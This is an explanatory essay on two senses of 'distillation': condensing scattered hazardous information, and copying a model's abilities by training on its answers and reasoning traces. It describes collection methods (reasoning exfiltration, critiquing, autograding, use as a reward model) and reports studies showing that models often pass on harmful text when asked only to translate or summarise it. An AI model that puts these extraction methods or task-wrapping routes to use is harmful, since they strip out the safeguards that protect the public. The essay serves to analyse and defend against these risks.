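# Distillation of harmful knowledge and how AI providers try to detect it

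## What does "distilling" harmful knowledge mean?

In AI safety, "distilling" harmful knowledge can mean two different things. One is using an AI model to turn scattered dangerous information into instructions that somebody could follow. The other is training a new AI model on the answers of an existing one, so that the new model picks up the existing model's abilities, perhaps without its safeguards against misuse. When AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI list "distillation" among the things they monitor for, they mean the second.

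Dyeing wool is a harmless example of how scattered information can be turned into instructions. An undergraduate wants to dye wool red with madder root and has found twenty articles. One gives the temperature of the bath, another explains why hard water shifts the colour, a third describes how to prepare the wool but leaves out the quantities, and several contradict each other. The undergraduate asks a chatbot for a one-page working method. To write it, the model has to choose which articles to trust, put the steps in order and fill in what the articles left out. Condensing information in this way becomes a worry when the subject is dangerous.

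A company that sells a homework app might have a small model of its own that is bad at algebra. The company writes a program that sends a million school algebra problems to a much better model over a few weeks and stores the answers. It then trains its own model on the problems and answers until that model produces similar answers. Nobody at the company needs to read any of them. This is *model distillation*. Engineers call the better model the teacher and the model in training the student. Unlike the undergraduate, who ends up with a page for a person to read, the company ends up with a model that can answer problems nobody put to the teacher.

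In the homework example, one problem together with its answer is an exchange. The company makes its exchanges through one or more accounts, the registrations under which customers use the model. All the requests that serve one purpose, across all accounts, make up a campaign. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic attributed a campaign of more than 13 million exchanges to the Chinese company MiniMax. A safeguard is any measure a provider uses to limit misuse of its model, such as training the model to refuse, checking who its customers are, or banning them. An especially important safeguard here is the classifier, a separate automated system that scores requests, answers or traffic for signs of misuse.

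### Which meaning the companies use

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model it considered too capable to offer the public without new safeguards. According to the launch post, the model's classifiers cover three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Distillation, the last item on that list, means extracting a model's capabilities to train another model. Because the word follows "biology and chemistry", readers could mistake it for the laboratory technique or for condensing dangerous biology into a recipe. Anthropic explains that it had found large-scale attempts to extract Claude's capabilities "to train competing models in authoritarian countries". The company writes that copying Fable 5 in this way could indirectly spread abilities close to the frontier,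 and that somebody could release them without appropriate safeguards. The news site Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, uses the clearer term "model-distillation requests".

In cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic's stated concern is that an answer will itself provide uplift, meaning help towards serious harm that a malicious person could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. In model distillation, any harm is indirect. The answer may not help anyone do anything bad, but it is used as training material, and harm may come later through a different model that other people run. Anthropic's classifiers therefore flag requests "as being part of such distillation attempts". An algebra problem contains nothing objectionable, so the classifier has to estimate whether it is part of a larger attempt.

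A request to condense something falls under the subject of the material, because condensing has no category of its own. For earlier models, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons; for Fable 5, at launch, they blocked most requests related to biology and chemistry. A request to condense hazardous biology therefore triggers the biology classifier. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, also sorts requests by subject. Its "bio" label covers requests that could enable biological harm, "such as dangerous lab methods", and its "cyber" label covers requests such as those for malware development. Neither label depends on whether the user wanted a summary, a translation or a correction. This seems sensible, because people often ask models to condense things, and a classifier for condensing itself would flag a lot of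 ordinary office work.

Confusing the two meanings leads to mistakes. When a biologist asks for a summary of the literature and gets an answer from the weaker model, the cause is more likely the subject than the summarising, and a reworded request on the same subject may well trigger the same classifier. But a biologist who then reads that Anthropic restricts "distillation" may conclude that asking for a summary was the problem.

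The mistake gets worse with statistics. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. That figure covers only training data for rival models, but a reader who takes "distilling" to mean condensing would read it as a claim that dangerous instructions had become ten or a hundred times harder to get out of Claude.

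The two problems overlap in one way. In February, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up to work on safety, published a short paper on distillation. The *Issue Brief* (2026) notes that scientific reasoning passed on through distillation may matter for work relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Model distillation could produce a student model with its teacher's scientific skill but none of its safeguards. That model would condense whatever its owner asked it to, even if the exchanges used to train it never touched a dangerous subject.

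### From compression method to safeguard category

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, introduced the term as the name of an engineering technique. The most accurate systems of the time were often very large networks, or groups of networks, that were too slow and expensive to serve to many users. Distillation trains a small network to imitate the large one's output probabilities, which contain more information than the right answer alone. For example, an image classifier might give a photograph a 90% chance of being a dog, 9% of being a wolf and almost none of being a teapot. From these probabilities, the small network can learn that dogs look more like wolves than like teapots. The same people usually owned both networks and used distillation to save money.

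Distillation of that kind is still routine. The Frontier Model Forum calls it authorised distillation when it happens within a single company or when an open-source model's licence permits it. Developers use it to fit models onto phones, to cut the cost and delay of each answer, and to adapt models to special fields such as the life sciences. Adversarial distillation, according to the Forum, often involves covert or indirect access to the teacher and often breaches the owner's terms of use. The Forum adds that an authorised distiller may be able to train on the teacher's inner activations or its full probabilities, while an adversarial one typically has only the outputs.

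The distinction therefore depends mostly on permission. The homework company's million exchanges are authorised distillation if its contract allows it to train on the teacher's answers, but the same exchanges are adversarial if the contract forbids it. The Forum acknowledges that every method in its catalogue also has benign uses. For example, one method is to ask a strong model to grade another model's answers and explain the marks, which many researchers also do to test their systems.

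The word "adversarial" can mislead here, as can the Forum's constant talk of "malicious actors". A firm that wants a cheap algebra tutor and ignores the contract is an adversary of the teacher model's owner, but it may not be planning to attack anyone. The safety argument holds even if the collector has no malice, as long as it copies powerful capabilities without the safety measures and lets other people use the result.

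By the summer the term had moved into security policy. On June 2, 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report called *Adversarial Distillation*. It treats the practice as a Chinese campaign to extract American AI capabilities, and places it in the context of China's growing shortage of computing power. A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5, with safeguards that included distillation, a term from the compression literature, as a named category.

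### What the companies call it now

The terminology is not settled. Anthropic uses the term "distillation attacks", which it defined in October as "covert, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract one model's capabilities and replicate them in another. OpenAI uses the term "adversarial distillation". Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, defines this as systematically taking a model's answers or reasoning without permission and using them to build a new model, copy the original or improve an existing one.

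These definitions overlap heavily but not completely. Anthropic's definition emphasizes secrecy and scale, while OpenAI's emphasizes whether the collection is unauthorized and systematic. For example, a small laboratory that openly collected five thousand answers against the terms of use, to refine a model it already had, would easily fit OpenAI's definition but barely fit Anthropic's. OpenAI also mentions reasoning separately from outputs, meaning the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Providers usually keep these traces at least partly hidden from users. The Frontier Model Forum considers them a prime target for distillers because they record how the model gets to its answer.

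OpenAI has since treated distillation as a safety issue. *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) begins by explaining why, then deals separately with protecting individual requests and investigating coordinated campaigns. However, OpenAI's newest system card (the report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a model's release) doesn't include distillation in its tracked categories of dangerous capability. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the models Astra and Sol, lists three: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The card covers distillation elsewhere, and Zvi Mowshowitz's topic-by-topic review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), gives it a separate entry after the safeguards for realtime models. Leaving distillation out of the tracked categories makes sense because they concern what a model can do, and distillation is something outsiders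 do to a model.

Anthropic's recent product documents are more confusing. The launch post of November 9, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), credits Fable with "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" in its introduction. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, names cybersecurity, biology and chemistry but doesn't mention distillation. The September report on the previous version, *System Card* (2026), also refers to high-risk, dual-use domains "such as biology and cybersecurity", where the same knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful ends.

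Anthropic probably hasn't dropped the category it announced in June, since in October it reported new methods against distillation and listed them under safeguards. These passages more likely omit distillation because they are meant to tell customers how Fable differs from Mythos, the same underlying model with looser restrictions for vetted users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, puts that difference primarily in biology and cybersecurity. Security teams and life scientists can apply to have restrictions relaxed, and the product page lists a verification programme for each. It lists none for distillation, so there is little reason to mention distillation when comparing the two products.

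Anthropic's developer documentation uses yet another set of categories. When a classifier stops a request, Anthropic returns one of five labels, or in some cases none. The labels are "cyber"; "bio"; "general_harms", for other parts of the usage policy; "frontier_llm", for requests that could help develop competing AI models; and "reasoning_extraction", for requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. None is called distillation. Distillers value reasoning traces, so "reasoning_extraction" presumably catches part of what Anthropic elsewhere calls distillation attacks, but Anthropic does not equate the two in the documentation. A developer can also trigger the label innocently with a template that asks the model to fill in a scratchpad before answering.

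The "frontier_llm" label looks like the obvious match and may be the worse one. The software developer Simon Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, quoted a passage from the Fable 5 system card in which Anthropic describes limits on requests about frontier model development, for example on building training infrastructure or designing AI chips. The same passage mentions "distillation attempts" separately, as the object of a different intervention. Asking Claude how to build a training system is asking for advice. Distillers can do without the advice, because what they want is the answers themselves, on any topic, as material. (Anthropic at first meant to apply the limits on development work without telling the user. It reversed that within 48 hours of a hostile reception, according to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.)

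### What condensing and model distillation share

Condensing and model distillation differ, but the harm in both comes from collecting many texts. No single article on madder root gives a complete method for dyeing wool, and a person who knew only the right temperature would ruin the wool. Similarly, a single algebra answer barely improves a student model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the collector can obtain and how much computing power is available for training. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax targeted coding and the use of software tools, which many honest customers also pay for.

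A provider can see the undergraduate's collection more easily than the homework company's. The undergraduate's may appear in one answer as the finished page, unless the undergraduate asks for each step on a different day and puts the page together at home. The homework company's collection exists only on the company's own disks, and the provider sees the exchanges one at a time unless it keeps a record of them. When Anthropic announced that it would retain all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, one of the reasons it gave was "attacks that operate across many requests".

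## If the facts are public, why is condensing them a harm?

Everything a person needs to know to bake a sourdough rye loaf is free online, along with a lot of wrong information. A search engine gives someone who has never baked a ranked list of pages. Turning those pages into a loaf takes more work, and a chatbot can now do much of it.

### What condensing adds to a search

Most pages about sourdough cover wheat. Rye forms little gluten and needs different handling, but a beginner who doesn't know this won't think to search for rye-specific instructions. A model asked for a rye method can select the pages that apply.

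It can also reject errors. Some rye recipes call for kneading until the dough turns elastic, an instruction that probably came from a wheat recipe. Rye dough never becomes elastic, so a beginner keeps kneading. A search engine may rank such a recipe highly because many people visit the page, and the reader has to resolve any contradiction with the next result.

A model can also put steps in the right order and fill in details that recipes leave out. The starter, the live culture of flour and water that makes the bread rise, needs feeding the evening before, yet many recipes mention it only when it goes into the bowl. Experienced bakers write "when the dough is ready" without explaining what ready looks like.

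The model may also fill the gap with something false. Testers at Anthropic found that Mythos 5 presented calculated quantities in chemistry with the same confidence whether it had sourced, interpolated or invented them. The testers could tell which only by recalculating the quantities. Such errors can spoil the result, which offers some protection in a dangerous subject, though nobody should rely on it.

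The recipe must also suit the person's kitchen and equipment. Whoever wrote the best one had a warm kitchen, a cast-iron pot and digital scales, but the beginner has a cold kitchen, a cake tin and measuring cups. A search won't find a recipe written for that kitchen, but a model can write one in seconds.

Then the loaf comes out wet and gummy. The baker may have cut it while it was hot, the oven may run cooler than its dial, or the starter may not have been sour enough. A search for "gummy rye bread" returns all three explanations. With a model, the baker can describe the loaf or upload a photograph, answer a question or two, and find out which remedy to try first. The baker can then describe how the next loaf turned out and get further advice.

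A friend who bakes or the members of a baking forum could do all of this, but friends know only some subjects, get tired of questions, and sometimes ask why a person wants to know. These limits hardly matter for bread, but they are an obstacle to a would-be attacker who needs an expert's help with a weapon, because the attacker has to find one who will help and keep quiet about it.

### The compilation principle

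The US government has a rule for harmless pieces of information that add up to something sensitive. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), on national security secrets, lets officials classify a compilation of items that are "individually unclassified". The compilation must reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal.

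A competitor might learn nothing from any one of a bakery chain's flour orders, a job advertisement and a planning notice, but could use all three to work out where and when the chain will open its next shop. That is an additional relationship in the order's sense, although no government would classify it.

The wording is older than the Obama order. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted the same sentence from an earlier order, EO 13292, when it reported that the Chief of Naval Operations had told Navy classifiers to give compilations more attention. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article in a classification society's periodical, starts with the opposite intuition, that it "might seem obvious" that unclassified items should stay unclassified when combined. The government could also avoid the problem by classifying the items that reveal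 the secret, but this works only while it still holds them, not once they are in university libraries.

The principle is a limited precedent for AI safeguards. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't apply to a private person who compiles journal articles. It also requires the classifying official to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and it forbids classifying basic research that has no clear connection to national security.

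The rule also concerns what a compilation reveals, while condensing mostly changes what a person can do. A good rye bread method, for example, gives instructions that work in a particular kitchen but reveals no secret. So the rule supports the general claim that a set of facts can be more sensitive than any single fact in it. It doesn't show that a summary of public facts is dangerous, because that depends on how much the summary helps.

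### Is skill the real barrier?

Sceptics doubt that condensing public information makes much difference. They argue that a determined person can find the information anyway, and that the hard part is practical skill, which reading alone doesn't teach. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise states that in biology, skill rather than knowledge is often the main barrier for an untrained person.

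Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, the physical and sensory know-how that people find hard to write down. Automation doesn't remove the need for it. *Creativity in the BioFoundry* (2026), a study of scientists who work with automated biology laboratories, gives the example of a log that shows the right temperature setting while the sample is heating incorrectly. Spotting the fault takes experience at the bench.

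The part of the objection about public information is weak, because time and expertise do stop people. The part about skill is much stronger.

Many people give up on a project because sorting through the reading would take months. A summary that saves them those months removes one obstacle, but it is harder to know whether it would also help them complete the practical work.

The usual reply to the skill argument is that models can now help with the practical work too, by troubleshooting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of practical virology questions on which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found models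 up to 90% more effective than human experts at troubleshooting experiments.

Models did less well on other tests. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory protocols, they were comparatively good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence but worse at tasks that called for an expert's feel for the best approach, which may explain their weaker results on troubleshooting and adaptation. Anthropic's reviewers likewise found that Mythos 5 recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes. And even an excellent answer about a gummy loaf may not improve the beginner's next one.

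### What the uplift trials found

Uplift trials measure that difference directly. Typically, one group gets a model and the internet, a control group gets the internet alone, and the researchers compare how well each does.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks represented parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They therefore had to condense the information themselves, or with a model's help, and then carry out the resulting procedure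 by hand. The models ran without safety classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

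So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account by the group that ran the trial, concludes with "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

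People with access to models made their first requests for materials sooner, but they chose the right materials about as often as people without access. In the DNA assembly task, the models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and reagents, which a novice is unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Some tacit skill is apparently already on the internet, in videos. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group managed it with no mentor and no model. The YouTube finding therefore supports the skill objection less than it may seem to, even though watching somebody's hands beat reading instructions.

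Results on computer-based problems look very different. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure, 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, so accuracy rose by a somewhat smaller factor. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. Nearly nine in ten novices with models gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them.

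Models gave no advantage on one set of tasks, a long virology design problem for which the researchers gave every participant the key published paper. The control group scored 0.58 and the model group 0.53. The researchers suspect that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If they are right, a good part of a model's contribution is finding the relevant source. The evidence for this is weak, because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

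Models also seem to help by correcting errors. In the written answers, access to models increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points but made no significant difference to independent explanation or research, even though participants most often named explanations and information retrieval as the most useful help. The models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices were probably discarding good advice.

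A third large study suggests that good instruction isn't the same as uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some used an unreleased Amazon model from the start, some had only internet search, and some began with search and revised their plans with the model a day later. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. A gain counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans.

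Only the radiological plans met that standard, and the biological ones gave the least cause for concern. Yet the graders judged the model's instruction expert-level in 19% of the biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones. An expert-level answer adds little if people can do about as well with a search engine, or if the rest of the plan fails. Amazon later changed the model's training and its content filter, and the model stayed below the thresholds when retested. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are expert guesses about what would have happened.

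The smaller trials point in several directions:

- The Los Alamos pilot had ten participants, by Gupta and colleagues' count, and leaned towards the AI group, but it was too small to show much.
- Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, with eight to ten people per condition, gave a ratio of 2.53 in favour of the model, according to the same comparison.
- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the Beam model helps novices more than Kimi K3, an existing model. The Beam group had fewer scores above zero and a lower top score, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A comparison of two models also can't show whether either one helps more than the internet alone.
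- RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found mostly insignificant uplift for complete cyberattacks. Nearly everyone failed the harder ones, with or without AI.

The UK institute's results are the most worrying evidence about what novices can do with AI. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. It adds that the institute's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. These findings are in tension with the trial by Hong and colleagues, but differences in the tasks or in the support participants received could explain this.

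*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes existing studies for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods, and the studies listed above show these problems. The two big biology trials also used models from mid-2025, about a year older than Fable 5, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. On this evidence, models help novices a lot with written biology problems, less reliably with complete plans, and perhaps modestly with lab work.

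These comparisons all concern novices, but the skill objection is weakest for people who already have the skill. A pastry chef who has never baked rye bread has the manual skill and lacks only the method. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge such gaps.

Anthropic found some support for this in a harmless exercise with Mythos 5, in which teams designed a defence against a crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with somebody skilled at using AI models. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outperformed all three teams with a plant disease specialist. The teams had 16 hours for work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, there were only six teams, and none worked without the model for comparison. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, every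 plan from the five teams using the model still had critical gaps.

### Harmful text in harmless tasks

People usually ask a model to summarise, translate or tidy up a text rather than to "condense" it. A model that has learned to refuse harmful *tasks* may therefore comply without considering what the text contains.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, including violence, hate and self-harm. They combined each text with nine harmless tasks and gave the resulting prompts to nine models. An automated moderation tool then classified each answer as harmful or not.

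| Task | Main source of the answer's content | Harmful answers, average of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | User's text | 51.2% |
| Summarisation | User's text | 40.0% |
| Polishing | User's text | 31.9% |
| Explanation | Both | 35.2% |
| Story writing | Both | 32.5% |
| Extension | Both | 26.8% |
| Dissemination | Model's own knowledge | 14.5% |
| Style writing | Model's own knowledge | 9.5% |
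| Topic writing | Model's own knowledge | 7.1% |

Models generally complied more when the user supplied the harmful material. Averaged over the tasks, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 4.3% for Llama 3 to 44.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 2, Gemma, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Vicuna and Qwen3 fell in between, in ascending order. Newer models didn't reliably give fewer harmful answers. GPT-5.2's rate was 35.5%, compared with 21.7% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo.

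The models could often detect harmful text when told to check for it. In a follow-up, Chu and colleagues asked six of them to translate 94 hateful texts and told them to check the text for safety first. The share of harmful answers fell below 5% for five of the models and from 100% to 27.7% for the sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The failure therefore seems to be mainly that the models don't make this check by default.

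Whether each of these answers was a failure is debatable. Chu and colleagues cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. But content moderators, historians and court interpreters have good reasons to want hateful texts translated. The percentages can't be applied to hazardous biology, because an uncensored model wrote the texts and none of the ten categories was weapons science.

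The case for judging content still seems sound to me as far as it goes, and classification officials came to the same view long ago. Under section 2.1 of the Obama administration's order, a person who summarises classified information must carry its markings over to the new document. Anthropic's subject-based classifiers follow similar logic. But a content check can only catch text that is harmful on its face, as all 1,357 texts were. Somebody who condenses twenty harmless articles, one request at a time, may never show the model a text that would fail the check.

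## What does a model learn from another model's answers, and do the safeguards come with it?

Someone who copies a model's abilities may never send it harmful text either. The homework company in the earlier example sends only school algebra, and every answer it stores would pass a content check. Providers still worry that this kind of copying produces models that are capable and unsafe. Whether they are right depends on what a student model does and doesn't learn from its teacher's answers.

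### Training on text

The company starts by collecting pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, *x*, and the teacher's answer to it, *y*. It then adjusts the student to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i)

θ stands for the student's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it responds. The index *i* numbers the pairs, and Σ means adding up over all of them. The expression p_θ(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, would write exactly the teacher's answer y_i when given the prompt x_i. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks, so the minus sign makes the loss large when the student would rarely have written what the teacher wrote.

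Models generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the teacher's answer is "x = 4", which is three tokens, and the student assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The product is 0.04, so this pair adds about 3.2 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.04) to the loss, mostly because of the low probability for "4". Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the total loss. If the three probabilities rise to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the pair adds only about 0.4.

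The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true or why the teacher gave it, so if the teacher gets a problem wrong, training pushes the student towards the same mistake. It also covers only the prompts that the company sent, which matters a great deal for safeguards.

The original method of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean requires the teacher's probabilities. In the example of the dog photograph, their student trains towards all of them, including 90% dog and 9% wolf, while a collector who sees only outputs gets the word "dog". But if the teacher picks its answers at random according to its probabilities, the collector could ask a thousand times and get about 900 dogs and 90 wolves. Training on those answers would give the student much the same probabilities. If the teacher gives answer *y* with probability q(y | x), the average loss on a prompt is −Σ q(y | x) log p_θ(y | x), where the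 sum is now over all possible answers. This loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

So training on text is a sampled and rather wasteful version of the original method. A paragraph has too many possible versions for a collector to recover their probabilities by repeating the same question, and asking a new one will usually teach the collector more. But any model can train on any other model's text, whereas matching probabilities token by token is awkward when two models divide words differently. A provider that keeps its probabilities secret therefore blocks the 2015 method but doesn't prevent the cruder method of training on text.

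### Why reasoning teaches more than answers

If one pipe fills a tank in 6 hours and another fills it in 3, together they fill it in 2 hours. A student trained on only the answer could get 2 by dividing 6 by 3, which is the wrong rule, and its loss on this problem would be just as low. For two pipes that take 6 hours each, however, the wrong rule gives 1 hour, while the right answer is 3. Training on enough problems of this sort will eliminate the wrong rule, but the collector has to obtain all of them.

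A reasoning trace gets rid of it much faster. The trace shows that one pipe fills a sixth of the tank in an hour and the other a third, so together they fill half, and the tank takes 2 hours. The student has to predict each step from the ones before it, and the same steps come up in problems about printers or bricklayers. The collector also gets a few dozen useful tokens from one request instead of a single number.

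The Frontier Model Forum lists three ways of collecting reasoning. In what it calls exfiltration, the collector asks the teacher model for its reasoning along with the answer and stores both with the prompt. In critiquing, the collector supplies a line of reasoning and asks the teacher to improve it. The teacher can then correct faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which checking against an answer key would miss. In autograding, the collector asks the teacher to mark an answer and explain its criteria, how it spots errors and how much weight each one gets.

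Marks are useful for reinforcement learning, a different kind of training in which the student attempts a problem many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, one of three Chinese laboratories it accused in February, used Claude as a reward model, the source of those scores, by having it grade answers against a rubric. Collectors also use teachers to write practice tasks, tens of thousands of them by Anthropic's account. The formula above doesn't describe this kind of training, because the student writes the text and the teacher only sets the tasks or marks the answers. A student that practises against a good marker might overtake its teacher, while one that only imitates has no obvious way to do so.

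The Forum's list includes another method, in which a third model learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student trains until the third model can't tell them apart. This method also needs only the teacher's outputs.

It is hard to tell from public evidence how much more a model learns from another model's reasoning traces than from its answers. The Forum gives no measurements. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert assumes that traces have a disproportionate effect. Providers evidently believe this too, since they hide their models' reasoning. An earlier Interconnects post suggests that Google probably stopped showing Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation.

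### Do students match their teachers?

The White House stated in an April 2026 memorandum that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can appear comparable on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true. His example was the cybersecurity ability of GLM-5.1, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

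The next model in that series, GLM-5.2, shows how uneven the comparison can be. Z.ai released it in June as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at Graphistry, a software company, suspected an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested all three models for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability.

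| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| CTF Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
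| ExploitBench | Building working attacks on known flaws | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

GLM-5.2 keeps up on questions with short answers but falls behind on long tasks. Imitation could produce this pattern. Suppose a teacher model gets each step of a task right 99.9% of the time and its student 98%. The difference would be hard to notice on a one-step question. But on a hundred-step task where any mistake means failure, the teacher would succeed about 90% of the time and the student about 13%.

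But the same arithmetic applies to any slightly less reliable model, however its makers trained it. The mathematics scores are also so close to 100% that they leave little room for a gap, and PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, so no developer can have prepared for it. A company that had less computing power, or had tuned its model to public benchmarks, might get similar scores without copying another model.

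Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, raises the same difficulty. Anthropic had also accused Moonshot, and the campaign it attributed to the company had concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, gave Kimi K3 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Moonshot's smaller supply of chips could also explain it.

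The performance of Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.3, is harder to explain by imitation. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, which was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. The company had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. If that practice was the main reason for the score, a ban on collecting another model's answers would not have prevented it, though a teacher model could still have helped set or mark the exercises.

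### Why refusals stay behind

A student model learns to refuse from examples of refusals, and the homework company's data has hardly any, because its million algebra problems give the teacher almost nothing to refuse. If fifty requests accidentally triggered refusals, they would make up 0.005% of the pairs, and the company would probably delete them because it wants a tutor that answers. The training loss is computed only on the remaining pairs, so it falls as the student gets better at algebra but doesn't depend on how the student would respond to a request for help with a weapon.

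The Frontier Model Forum draws the same conclusion for programming, warning that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any" of the source model's safety training. Anthropic also considers such models unlikely to retain safeguards, and adds that the risk multiplies if their makers publish them. Their reasoning is sound but limited, and neither supports the claim with test results.

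Many of the teacher's safeguards, such as classifiers, identity checks and account bans, work outside the model. A student could therefore copy every one of the teacher's answers and still have none of these safeguards.

The student may still refuse some requests. It usually starts as an already trained model, perhaps with refusals of its own, and its makers can add more, including refusals copied from the teacher. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from such subjects. The collector decides which behaviour to copy, and a conscientious one could also copy the teacher's refusals to help with weapons.

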